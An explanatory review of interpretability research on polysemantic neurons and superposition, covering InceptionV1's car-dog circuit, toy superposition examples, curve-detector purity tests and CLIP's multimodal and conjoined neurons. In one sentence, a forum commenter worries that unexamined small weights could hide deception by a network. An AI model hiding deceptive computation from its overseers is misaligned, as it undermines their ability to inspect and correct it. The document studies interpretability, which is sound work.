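The bottlenecks didn't force the network to mix the car detector with other features in mixed4d either. *Visualizing Weights* describes bottleneck layers as often polysemantic because they compress so much information into so few channels, and a layer that squeezes 512 channels into 32 can hardly keep them all separate. But the 1×1 branch of mixed4d has 112 neurons that read mixed4c directly, with no bottleneck. Any one of them could have copied the car detector, with a weight of 1 on 4c:447 and 0 on every other channel. That neuron couldn't have done anything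 else, though, so keeping a pure car neuron may have meant giving up more than it seems.

It is harder to show that a mixture is useful than that it is avoidable, because an avoidable mixture could also be an accident of training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), whose group at Anthropic included Olah, allowed for this possibility in *Softmax Linear Units*. They preferred superposition as an explanation for why features fail to line up with neurons, but wrote that the failure "could simply be chance".

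Mixing could plausibly save neurons in a network that has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. However, mixed4d has 528 neurons and mixed4c has 512, so a drop in the number of neurons can't explain why the network lost its car neuron. The pressure to save neurons would have to come from mixed4d representing more features than mixed4c, or from cars mattering less at that stage. Either could be true, but the team gave no evidence for either.

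The team also didn't report testing whether later layers recover the features that the network has mixed. They wrote that the model can accurately retrieve "the dog feature" in a later layer, which is a slightly odd example because the car feature is the one that has lost its own neuron. Both have to be recoverable for the arrangement to work. One test would be to record the outputs of mixed4d for many photographs and check whether a weighted sum of them can pick out the cars. Success would show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Cutting the connections from 4c:447 to the dog neurons would be more informative. If those neurons carry the car feature onward, the network should get worse at recognizing cars. If the connections are accidental, it should do about as well as before, and might get slightly better at recognizing dogs.

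The team planned to test their account of the dog-head circuit in a later article by editing the circuit's weights, but mentioned no similar plan for the car circuit.

The circuit mixes cars with dogs in mixed4d, but the neuron it was meant to help explain, 4e:55, responds to cars and cats one layer later. This neuron takes its input from mixed4d, so it may collect its car signal from 4d:241, 4d:277, 4d:417 and similar neurons, canceling out the dogs. If so, it would be a good example of a feature being retrieved and then mixed again. But the essay contains no circuit for 4e:55, so it explains the neuron only by analogy.

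### Five features in four neurons

A small invented example shows how a network can separate two features after adding them together, and when it can't.

Take a layer with four neurons, each of which detects one dog feature. The network also needs to store a car feature but has no neuron to spare, so when a car is present it adds ½ to all four neurons. In other words, the direction for the car is (½, ½, ½, ½), while the direction for the first dog feature is (1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. All five directions have length 1. Call the outputs of the four neurons x₁ to x₄. The next layer can then read the features with ordinary ReLU neurons:

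car = 2 · ReLU(½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − ½)

dogᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − the mean of the other three)

The car reading works because a car raises the total to 2, while one dog feature raises it only to 1, which the −½ cancels exactly. The dog reading works because a car raises all four neurons equally, so no neuron stands out from the others. The results for a few inputs are:

| What is present | Outputs x₁ to x₄ | Car reading | Dog readings |
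|---|---|---|---|
| First dog feature | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Car | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Car and first dog feature | 1½, ½, ½, ½ | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| First two dog features | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | ⅔, ⅔, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present at full strength, the next layer recovers the values of all five features exactly from only four neurons. All four neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to a dog feature and to cars.

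Without the bias of −½, a single dog feature would give a car reading of 1, half of what an actual car would give. The bias removes this interference but also removes weak signals, so a car at half strength gives a reading of 0. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) later trained small networks that learned to use negative biases in a similar way.

Two dog features together produce a false reading for a car, and different weights wouldn't fix this. The first two dog features give the outputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and the last two give (0, 0, 1, 1). These average to (½, ½, ½, ½), which is what a car gives. A weighted sum plus a bias preserves averages, so if the reading for a car is 1, the reading for at least one of the two pairs must be 1 or more.

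This suggests that the essay's condition, that cars and dogs don't appear together, isn't quite right. In the example, a car and a dog together do only moderate harm, because the next layer still reads the dog correctly and detects the car, though at twice its proper strength. The network falsely detects a car when two dog features are active at once. When a network spreads a feature over several neurons, it therefore also matters how often the main features of those neurons occur together. This may be rare for detectors of different breeds, but it would be common for detectors of snouts and floppy ears, which tend to appear on the same head.

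Spreading the car feature over many neurons, instead of storing it in one, makes dog features less likely to be mistaken for a car. In a layer of n neurons, a car feature that adds 1/√n to each neuron still has length 1, but each dog feature overlaps with it by only 1/√n. It then takes √n dog features at once to produce the same signal as a car, which is 4 in a layer of 16 neurons and 8 in a layer of 64.

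Interference also depends on where objects are in the image. A convolutional layer has separate outputs for each position, so a dog on the left of a photograph and a car on the right may not interfere with each other. By mixed4d, however, each neuron receives input from a large part of the image, and a dog looking out of a car window would cause interference in any case.

### How many directions fit in a layer

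The example adds only one feature to four neurons. In a footnote, Olah and colleagues suggested that the potential gain is much larger, because an n-dimensional space has room for only n orthogonal vectors but exponentially many almost orthogonal ones. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product, or overlap, is 0, so neither interferes with the other. They are almost orthogonal if the overlap is small.

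The essay includes no calculation, but a standard argument gives a rough number. Choose N directions of length 1 at random in n dimensions.

1. For any two of them, the probability that they overlap by ε or more, in either the positive or the negative direction, is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2).
2. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than N²·exp(−nε²/2).
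3. If N is no larger than exp(nε²/4), this expected number is less than 1.
4. An average below 1 means that some choices of directions have no bad pairs at all. So at least exp(nε²/4) directions fit with all overlaps below ε.

This number grows exponentially with n, in line with the footnote, but it depends heavily on how much overlap the network can tolerate. Mixed4c has 512 neurons. For ε = 0.3 the exponent is 512 × 0.09 / 4 = 11.52, which guarantees about 100,000 directions. For ε = 0.2 it is 5.12, which guarantees only about 170, fewer than the 512 directions the neurons provide with no overlap.

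An overlap of 0.3 isn't small, either. If four active features each overlap with a fifth by almost 0.3, together they can add nearly 1.2 to the fifth feature's reading when it is absent. So a layer can store a very large number of features only if few of them are active at the same time.

The calculation also assumes that neuron outputs can be negative, but a ReLU never outputs less than 0. The overlap of two directions with no negative entries can't be negative, and it is zero only if they share no neurons. If all the minus signs are dropped from random directions in a wide layer, a typical pair overlaps by about 0.64, which is far from orthogonal. Interference also accumulates faster, because there are no negative overlaps to cancel the positive ones.

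ReLU layers can still hold many features, but each feature must use only a small fraction of the neurons. For example, we can divide 512 neurons into 16 groups of 32 and have each feature use one neuron from each group with strength ¼, which again gives a direction of length 1. Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers use to correct errors in stored data, let us choose 32⁴ such features, or about a million, so that no two share more than 3 of their 16 neurons. Their overlap is then at most 3/16, or about 0.19. The random argument guarantees only 170 directions for a similar overlap, so 170 is a very loose lower limit.

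The restriction also applies only to how a layer stores features. The next layer can read them with negative weights, as the dog readings in the example do. But these calculations show only that a layer has room for the features. They can't show whether training real networks produces such arrangements, or whether photographs contain enough features that are rarely active together.

### Superposition as a phenomenon and as a hypothesis

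Olah and colleagues described superposition in two ways. When they first mentioned it, they said that a circuit spreads a single feature over many neurons, "presumably to pack more features" into a layer of limited size. Researchers can look for this spreading in the weights, but its purpose is a guess, as "presumably" indicates. In discussing the car circuit, they used the name for the mixing itself, then explained that it saves neurons.

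A layer can have spreading without packing. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one with direction (0.8, 0.6) and the other with direction (0.6, 0.8). Each feature uses both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic, but the layer holds no more features than it would if each had its own neuron. Packing without spreading isn't possible, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least some features must share neurons.

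The car circuit is evidence of spreading. Showing packing as well would require counting more than 528 features in mixed4d, and the team offered no such count. This matters because later authors settled on packing as the definition of superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, defines it similarly and explicitly distinguishes it from polysemanticity. By this stricter definition, the car circuit suggests superposition but doesn't establish it.

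The word "superposition" has also referred sometimes to an observation and sometimes to an explanation. In March 2020 the team wrote "We call this phenomenon superposition", as if they had observed it. They listed it as a "circuit motif", a term from systems biology for a pattern that recurs across a network. They also listed unioning over cases and equivariance, in which weights rotate with the orientation of the feature they detect. The essay gives only one worked example of superposition, so readers had to take its recurrence on trust. Olah had already presented the ideas in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI, in 2019.

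The phrase "superposition hypothesis" does not appear in the essay. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues still used only the word "superposition" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where they described the layers of a language model as "communicating in superposition". They meant that the channel between the layers has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons sending information through it. The full phrase was in print by June 27, 2022, in *Softmax Linear Units*, where Elhage and colleagues treated it as an established name, so it may have been in use earlier.

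They also drew a distinction that the 2020 essay had blurred, using "polysemanticity" for the observation that neurons respond to multiple features and "superposition" for the proposed explanation. They wrote that interpretability researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, "but there is little evidence". In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* included a section titled "The Superposition Hypothesis". Elhage and colleagues wrote in the paper that they knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network, which implies that they did not think the car circuit had done so.

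The word "superposition" and a similar idea had already appeared in research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. In a paper published in its final form in 2018, Arora and colleagues found that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings. They described these meanings as lying in "linear superposition" and recovered them with sparse coding, a method that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. Olah and colleagues proposed something similar for neurons, but without a method for undoing the mixture.

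*Zoom In* doesn't include that paper among its 44 references. The team may have arrived at the name independently, since "superposition" is a standard physics term for adding waves or states together. Goh and colleagues did cite the paper a year later, in their article on CLIP.

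## What polysemantic neurons meant for reverse engineering InceptionV1, 2020 to early 2021

The OpenAI team had a practical reason to care why polysemantic neurons form, because these neurons hindered the whole effort to reverse engineer InceptionV1. In a June 2020 talk, Olah said that reverse engineering a network takes two steps, neither of them easy. The first is to correctly understand all the neurons, and the second is to understand the weights that connect them. A polysemantic neuron makes the first step harder because someone has to find all of its meanings. It causes more trouble in the second, because the weights can remain unreadable even after someone has found every meaning.

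### One weight, 25 connections

The weight between two pure neurons is easy to interpret. If a wheel detector has a large positive weight to a car detector, wheels are evidence for cars. But Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time. Training may have produced the weight for only one of the 25 pairings, but it also applies to the other 24, because the later neuron multiplies its input by the same number whatever caused that input.

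Five meanings per neuron was only an illustration, and the team didn't estimate how many a typical polysemantic neuron has. If two connected neurons had two meanings each, the weight between them would stand for four connections. The problem also grows with the length of a circuit. A path through four layers, like the one in the dog-head circuit, has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible readings if every neuron on it has five meanings.

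The invented layer that stores four dog features and a car feature in four neurons shows how misleading a single weight can be. The next layer's car reading simplifies to:

car = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)

Each of the four neurons connects to the car detector with a weight of 1. The weight from x₁ is there because cars activate x₁, but dogs activate it too, and someone who had identified it as a dog neuron would wrongly conclude that dogs excite the car detector. A single dog feature leaves the detector at 0, because the bias cancels it. To discover this, they would have to know that cars activate all four neurons, and look at the four weights and the bias together. In a real layer, that could mean considering hundreds of neurons at once. The team's main argument for studying circuits was that they are small enough to test rigorously, and polysemantic neurons undermine that argument.

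Polysemantic neurons also make experiments harder to interpret. Olah reported that when the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This result is easy to interpret because the neuron detects only one thing. Removing 4e:55 would presumably affect the classification of both cats and cars, and a drop in accuracy on cars wouldn't show which of the neuron's connections had mattered.

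The team called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their research program. They thought they could still describe each case in which such a neuron fires and reason about its circuits "to some extent", as they had with the car circuit.

### How much of the network the team understood

Olah gave the talk in an online tutorial at CVPR 2020, a computer vision conference, three months after *Zoom In*. He said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's about 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision (the first five layers).

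Those five layers have 1,056 neurons, so 80% would be about 845, leaving around 2,150 well-understood neurons in the rest of the network. If the rest has about 9,000 neurons, as the total of 10,000 implies, the team understood roughly a quarter of them. Counting only the outputs of the main layers gives 4,752 later neurons, and the share could be as high as 45%. On either count, the team understood the later layers much less well than the early ones.

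The slides don't define "quite well" or separate the other 7,000 neurons into those the team had tried and failed to understand and those nobody had examined closely. So 70% is not an estimate of the share of neurons that are polysemantic.

The early layers were easier to reverse engineer because they are close to the pixels and have relatively few neurons. Neurons that react to several unrelated concepts also begin to appear only in mixed4d, well past the early layers, according to Schubert's notes on the network. Distill published the team's survey of the early layers in 2020 as part of the Circuits thread. The survey sorted all 1,056 neurons in these layers into families, such as curve detectors and color contrast detectors. It grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network.

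The survey's labels varied greatly in quality. The team planned whole articles about some neurons but had spent only a few minutes on many others. They suspected that some families of neurons were real, but they had grouped others for convenience or had little confidence in them. They couldn't simply describe many units in mixed3b, the last of the five layers. Some of these seemed to be a step toward detecting parts of animals but still responded to many other things.

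It is unclear whether neurons that respond to a confusing set of images are polysemantic. A partial detector for animal legs, for example, could respond to many other things that later layers may rule out. A neuron could also have a single meaning that nobody has thought of or named yet. The team was at first baffled by the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, but later found them simple.

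In the best case, the team understood neurons well enough to rebuild them, not just label them. According to Olah's slides, the hand-built version of the curve detectors covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the team tested this version on drawn curves, and it approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. In the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit the team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. That is on the order of 1% of InceptionV1's several million parameters, in a part of the network where most neurons appear to be pure.

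### Testing one neuron for purity

Showing that a neuron has only one meaning is hard, even for a curve detector. The team's most careful attempt was on 3b:379, one of ten curve detectors they studied in mixed3b. They claimed that none of the ten had a meaningful secondary function.

Feature visualization gave some support for this. Optimization always produced curves, even with a diversity term that rewarded different kinds of images. A neuron that responded about equally to two kinds of stimulus, as 4e:55 seems to, would probably have produced both. Feature visualization could still have missed a second stimulus that excites the neuron only weakly.

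*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) relied mainly on this kind of evidence for a family of 15 neurons in mixed3a. The team was "reasonably confident" that the diversity term would have revealed any other pattern these neurons were sensitive to. They also checked the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, tested the neurons on artificial patterns and traced their weights. None of these methods shows which photographs activate the neurons weakly.

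For 3b:379, the team did look at weak activations, in the more than 800 photographs that Cammarata labeled without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. To choose the photographs, they divided the neuron's range into bins 100 units wide and drew the same number at random from each. Without equal numbers, almost all of them would have come from the bottom of the range. Cammarata sorted them into four groups:

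- curves in roughly the neuron's preferred orientation
- imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly misoriented or interrupted by an angle
- curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation
- images with no curve

The groups mixed at weak activations, so the overall result depends on how much those activations count. If every time the neuron fires counts equally, weak activations dominate the result. The team instead weighted each activation by its size, a measure they called contribution to expected value, and got 55% for curves and imperfect curves.

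The neuron's average output is the sum of x · p(x) over all possible outputs x, where p(x) is how often the neuron outputs x. If c(x) is the fraction of photographs at that level that show a curve or an imperfect curve, then the share of the average that comes from curves is:

share = Σ x · p(x) · c(x) / Σ x · p(x)

Suppose that a neuron outputs 0 in 890 of 1,000 cases, 50 in another 100 cases, and 500 in the last 10. The weak cases (100 × 50) and the strong cases (10 × 500) each contribute 5,000 to the total output. If 15% of the weak cases and 95% of the strong ones are curves, then curves account for (750 + 4,750) / 10,000 = 55% of the output but only about 22% of the cases in which the neuron fires.

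These numbers are invented, but they show that a neuron with a figure of 55% can still be very reliable when it fires strongly. The measure is reasonable because what a neuron passes on to the next layer is proportional to its output. The team considered it conservative because some later operations keep only the largest value in a neighborhood and ignore the weak ones.

The team had some direct evidence that labeling errors account for part of the other 45%. For any photograph, they could calculate exactly how much each neuron in mixed3a contributed to 3b:379's sum before the ReLU. They turned these contributions into pictures, which revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages and found it hard to tell subtle curves from illusions.

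These pictures may make the neuron look somewhat more accurate than it is. Its largest inputs come from earlier curve and line detectors, so a picture of what activated it will tend to contain curves and lines even if those detectors fired by mistake. The pictures are good evidence that the neuron fired through its usual circuit, but weaker evidence that the photograph contained a curve.

The labeling could also have missed a second meaning, because everything without a curve went into one group, even if a small part of that group shared some other theme. Sampling may miss rare stimuli too. If 50 photographs are sampled from a bin and labeled, a stimulus that accounts for 1% of the cases in that bin will be absent from the sample about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), and one that accounts for 5% will be absent about 8% of the time.

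Inspecting the weights doesn't settle whether curve detectors respond only to curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the circuit that anything else activates these neurons, but acknowledged that it contains many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. They therefore concluded in *Zoom In* only that if other stimuli do activate the neurons, those stimuli are rare or have weaker effects.

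The test would also take a lot of work to repeat. The team expected the curve detectors to take a week, but they took months. Labeling 800 photographs for each of 10,000 neurons would take 8 million labels, or about 11,000 hours at five seconds each. A large group could manage this, but it would first need to know which categories to use. The team already had a good hypothesis to test for 3b:379, but finding the categories is most of the work for a polysemantic neuron.

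### Questions that remained in June 2020

Olah ended the CVPR talk with a list of open questions about the project, several of them about polysemantic neurons, including how widespread they are and why they form. *Zoom In* had already proposed superposition as an answer to why they form, so Olah's listing the question as open suggests that the team didn't regard superposition as established.

The team also had no good estimate of how common polysemantic neurons were, partly because the only way to identify one was to have someone study it. Olah asked whether they could be identified without human inspection. Automatic labels of the kind Bau and colleagues developed were not enough, since many looked wrong when the team compared them with its own labels for mixed3b. For example, the best match for neuron 372 was "cat", but the neuron seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. A method that makes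 this kind of mistake about a neuron with one meaning would also be unreliable for neurons with several.

Olah also asked whether there are "hidden features" that researchers never see because they are always small parts of many neurons. Such features would be a more serious problem than a neuron with two obvious meanings, because they would affect even neurons that seem to have only one.

Suppose 16 neurons each respond to a main feature with strength 1, and a hidden feature adds ¼ to all of them. The hidden feature's direction also has length 1, so the next layer can read it just as well as the main features. But when researchers sort photographs by how strongly they activate one of these neurons, clear examples of its main feature rank first, at 1, and photographs of the hidden feature rank far below, at ¼. Feature visualization would probably miss the hidden feature for the same reason.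 If it were spread evenly over all 528 neurons of mixed4d, it would add only about 0.04 to each.

Optimizing an image for all 16 neurons together would reveal the hidden feature, but only to someone who already knew which neurons to combine. Studying a neuron's full range of activations could also provide a hint. If the hidden feature is four times as common as the neuron's main feature, the two contribute equally to its average output. The unexplained 45% for 3b:379 might include such a feature, but noise and labeling errors could explain it just as well.

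Because some features may be hidden, convincing descriptions of 80% of early neurons wouldn't necessarily cover 80% of the features in those layers. A team could describe the main function of every neuron in a network and still miss many of the features it represents.

### Small weights and bottlenecks

By February 2021, the team had begun to worry that polysemanticity was also a problem in the connections between neurons. *Visualizing Weights* said that, given polysemantic neurons, the long tail of small weights the team usually left unexamined could contain something important and subtle.

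Small weights can have a large combined effect when a feature is spread across many neurons. As a rough example, suppose a neuron has 512 inputs, 10 with a weight of 1 and 502 with a weight of 0.05. The small weights account for only 11% of the sum of the squared weights. Now suppose a feature is spread evenly over the 502 neurons with small weights. If its direction has length 1, it adds 1/√502, or about 0.045, to each of them. Its total effect on the later neuron is 502 × 0.05 × 0.045, or about 1.1, which is slightly more than the effect of a feature that has its own neuron and a weight of 1.

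This works only because all the small weights have the same sign. If half of them were negative at random, their effects would mostly cancel, and it would be safe to ignore them. The tail's importance therefore depends on whether the small weights line up with some feature. Checking that requires knowing the feature's direction, since the size of the weights can't show it.

In a forum discussion of *Zoom In*, the essay by Olah and colleagues, one commenter had similarly worried that researchers might become very good at telling stories about 95% of the weights while the other 5% hid something important, such as deception. Another suggested rebuilding the 95% independently and measuring how much performance the network lost. That test would be useful, but the rebuilt network could perform almost as well on average and still lack a rare function.

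For the curve and car circuits, the team multiplied together the weights on either side of a bottleneck. This also let them skip the bottleneck's neurons, which *Visualizing Weights* describes as often polysemantic. Skipping them helps when the neurons in the wider layers each respond to a single feature, but in the later part of the network many of those neurons are polysemantic too.

The team also tried to summarize weights with a few components, each a combination of neurons. This worked well for the high-low frequency detectors, where two components, one for fine texture and one for coarse, explained much of the structure. But they warned that components can be polysemantic too. For a boundary detector, a basic version of the method puts detectors for opposite changes in texture into the same component. The method is also poorly suited to superposition, because it looks for a few components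 that summarize many neurons, while a layer with more features than neurons needs more components.

### The first proposed remedies

In a single sentence, *Zoom In* suggested two possible ways to deal with polysemantic neurons. Researchers might "unfold" a network to turn its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

Olah and colleagues didn't explain how to unfold a network, but the superposition hypothesis suggests what it would involve. Researchers would have to find the direction of every feature in a layer, work out how strongly each feature is present from the neurons' mixed outputs, and rewrite the weights to connect features instead of neurons. The new layer would be wider. A single weight between two neurons with five meanings each would become 25 weights, ideally most of them close to zero.

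In the example with four neurons, the unfolded layer would have five neurons, one for each dog feature and one for cars. The next layer's car detector would have a weight of 1 on the car neuron and 0 on the others, which is much easier to read than four equal weights and a bias.

An unfolded network can't match the original exactly and also have neurons that each respond to only one feature. When two dog features are present at once, interference in the original layer makes it falsely signal a car. If the new car neuron doesn't fire, the unfolded network no longer behaves like the one it is supposed to explain. If it does fire, it responds to some pairs of dog features as well as to cars. This may not matter much when such errors are rare.

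Olah and colleagues compared the problem to research on disentangled representations, in which researchers try to make separate variables in a model track separate properties of the data. They noted that this research tended to focus on known features of generative models, which produce images instead of classifying them. In InceptionV1, the team was still trying to find the features, and any list they drew up in advance would omit the hidden ones.

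Training a network without polysemantic neurons would avoid the need to unfold it. If the superposition hypothesis is right, however, the network would have to be wider or represent fewer features, because a layer of four pure neurons can hold only four features. If most polysemantic neurons are instead accidents of training, the network might need little extra width and lose few features, so measuring these changes would partly test the hypothesis. *Visualizing Weights* mentions a related hope, that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, would have no long tail of small weights to worry about. But it calls it speculative whether conclusions about sparse networks would apply to ordinary ones. Likewise, explaining a specially trained network would not explain InceptionV1.

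In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah also hoped that the problem might shrink as models improved. Olah said that weak models often seemed to entangle many things, while stronger ones often had crisper features. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether small models were putting several concepts into the same circuit because they had too few parameters. Olah thought that was probably part of the reason, but added that weak models may also be unable to compute the right abstractions at all. Olah's best evidence was a paper by Jacob Hilton, in which features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse. But making the data more diverse is different from making a model larger or more accurate, and the 2023 comparison of nine vision models found no modern one that was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

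## Multifaceted and conjoined neurons in CLIP, March 2021

Goh and colleagues found that many of CLIP's neurons were far more abstract than those in InceptionV1. They also found polysemantic neurons, including some that mixed concepts with little in common except similar names. CLIP should have had few of these if they came mainly from weak models and narrow training data. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, whereas CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it.

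### CLIP and its last convolutional layer

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. Each turns its input into a vector, and training adjusts both networks so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's.

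The team studied CLIP's image network, mainly a mid-sized version called RN50-x4, and focused on its last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 neurons. The network has only one step after this layer, which uses attention to combine the positions in the picture into a single vector. These neurons are therefore very close to the point where CLIP compares pictures with captions.

This may explain why they are so abstract. Networks that process text tend to learn features for topics. For CLIP's text and image networks to produce matching outputs, either the text network has to lose those features or the image network has to learn visual counterparts.

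### The Spider-Man neuron

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first striking example, neuron 244, by looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". The team compared it with a person detector from InceptionV1, which responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The Spider-Man neuron looks more like a human neuron that neuroscientists described in *Nature* in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

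Goh and colleagues called such neurons multimodal and regarded them as extreme examples of multifaceted neurons. Each one responds to inputs that look nothing alike but belong to one subject. The team compared the neurons to topics because they also fire, though more weakly, for associated things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for breakfast. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had used the Halle Berry neuron as an example of a multifaceted neuron in 2016.

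The team didn't count these neurons as polysemantic, since that term covers only neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) later drew the same distinction. It seems justified for neurons that respond to both words and pictures of the same thing, because the rest of CLIP often treats the two alike. When the team wrote "trash" in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing less than 8% of the pixels, a linear classifier on top of CLIP labeled 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers.

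Spiders and Spider-Man are a harder case because a photograph of a spider on a leaf needs a different caption from a photograph of a child in a costume. CLIP therefore needs other neurons to help tell them apart. Neuron 244 has a single meaning only if "things to do with spiders" counts as one feature. That is reasonable for a topic, but Olah and colleagues had applied a stricter standard to curve detectors.

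The team examined a few neurons across their whole range of activations. For a Donald Trump neuron, they labeled about 650 images without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it less.

The same method gave a less tidy result for an East Africa neuron. Flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. The team suggested, plausibly, that flags are rare but strong evidence of a region, while every picture of a person contains the weaker evidence of ethnicity. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would have missed most of what activates the neuron.

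### A count of 50 neurons

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable so far. In whole neurons, that is 38, 9 and 3. They gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share, which matches the usual formula:

0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.76 ± 0.12

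"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" gives no confidence interval for the share of neurons that are polysemantic. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, puts it at about 10% to 31%, or roughly 250 to 790 neurons in a layer of 2,560. The sample is therefore large enough to show that polysemantic neurons aren't rare, but too small to show whether they make up a tenth of the layer or almost a third.

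The judgments may be a bigger source of error than the sample size. The team didn't report how many people judged each neuron or how often they agreed, and the boundary between the categories is hard to draw when a topic can include loose associations. One neuron responds to waste containers and the word "garbage", but also to necklaces. An entrepreneurship neuron fires weakly for California on a map. The same problem affected the team's estimate of how many neurons represent geographic regions, which was about 4% under a conservative definition and as much as 8% under a more liberal one.

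The count also lacks a baseline. The team had the impression that neurons are more interpretable than random directions, but didn't report the same count for 50 random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. If this also held for CLIP, the 76% would be weak evidence that neurons are more interpretable than other directions.

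It is also unclear whether CLIP has fewer polysemantic neurons than a network trained on ImageNet, because the team published no comparable count for InceptionV1. *CoE* (2025) used an automated score that rated a CLIP ResNet-50 as more polysemantic than an ImageNet ResNet-50. However, it tested both on ImageNet photographs, which are unlike much of CLIP's training data, and suggests that this raised CLIP's score. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) also reported neurons that each respond to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, in a version of CLIP whose image network is a transformer rather than a ResNet.

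### Faceted feature visualization

An ordinary feature visualization of the Spider-Man neuron could show a spider, a costume, lettering, or a mix of all three. Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which lets researchers choose the facet to draw.

The researcher first collects pictures on a theme, such as text, faces or architecture. A linear probe then learns to distinguish them from ordinary pictures, using the activations in one of the network's lower layers. The procedure optimizes an image x to maximize

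f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where:

- g(x) is the list of activations that the image produces in the lower layer.
- f is the rest of the computation, from that layer up to the chosen neuron, so f(g(x)) is the neuron's activation.
- ∇f(g(x)) is the gradient, which gives the change in the neuron's activation per unit of change in each lower activation.
- ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
- w is the list of weights that the probe learned, and wᵀ takes the dot product with it.

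The product g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the neuron, so the second term is large when the contributions come from activations associated with the theme.

A simpler method would be to add wᵀg(x), which rewards anything that looks like the theme. Suppose the lower layer has one channel for the letters of "spider", one for other letters and one for webs. The neuron's activation is twice the first channel plus twice the third, and a probe for text gives both letter channels a weight of 1 and webs a weight of 0. Raising each channel by 1 then raises the objective by these amounts:

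| Channel | Neuron's activation alone | With wᵀg(x) added | Faceted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of "spider" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Other letters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Webs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The neuron's activation alone doesn't favor letters over webs. The simpler method favors letters that excite the neuron, but it also favors irrelevant ones. The faceted objective favors only letters that excite the neuron, because the gradient for the others is zero. The team found that the faceted objective produced far better images than the simpler method.

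A drawback of the method for studying polysemantic neurons is that someone has to think of each theme in advance. The diversity term used on 4e:55, by contrast, could reveal an unexpected second meaning. The faceted objective also exaggerates the chosen facet. In the example, letters and webs excite the neuron equally, but the objective scores letters twice as high. A clear image of a word therefore shows that the word can excite the neuron, but not how strongly the neuron responds to text compared with other inputs.

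### Neurons with suspicious links

Unlike those in InceptionV1, the polysemantic neurons in CLIP often mixed concepts that had what the team called "suspicious links". The team's examples were a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, one for Christmas and "ass", and one for actors and velociraptors.

Spelling seems to link the concepts in each case. The first three names start with "Phil", "actor" is two edits away from "raptor", and "Christmas" shares the letters "as" with "ass". Goh and colleagues called these neurons conjoined, meaning that the concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here their written names, and then spread out from it in different directions.

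The team had considered that 4e:55 might respond to a feature shared by cats and cars, or might compute OR(cat, car). They described a conjoined neuron as a midpoint between these possibilities. It responds to clearly independent concepts, but those concepts share a low-level feature in another facet. If such neurons are real, 4e:55 could be one of them, with eyes and headlights as the link.

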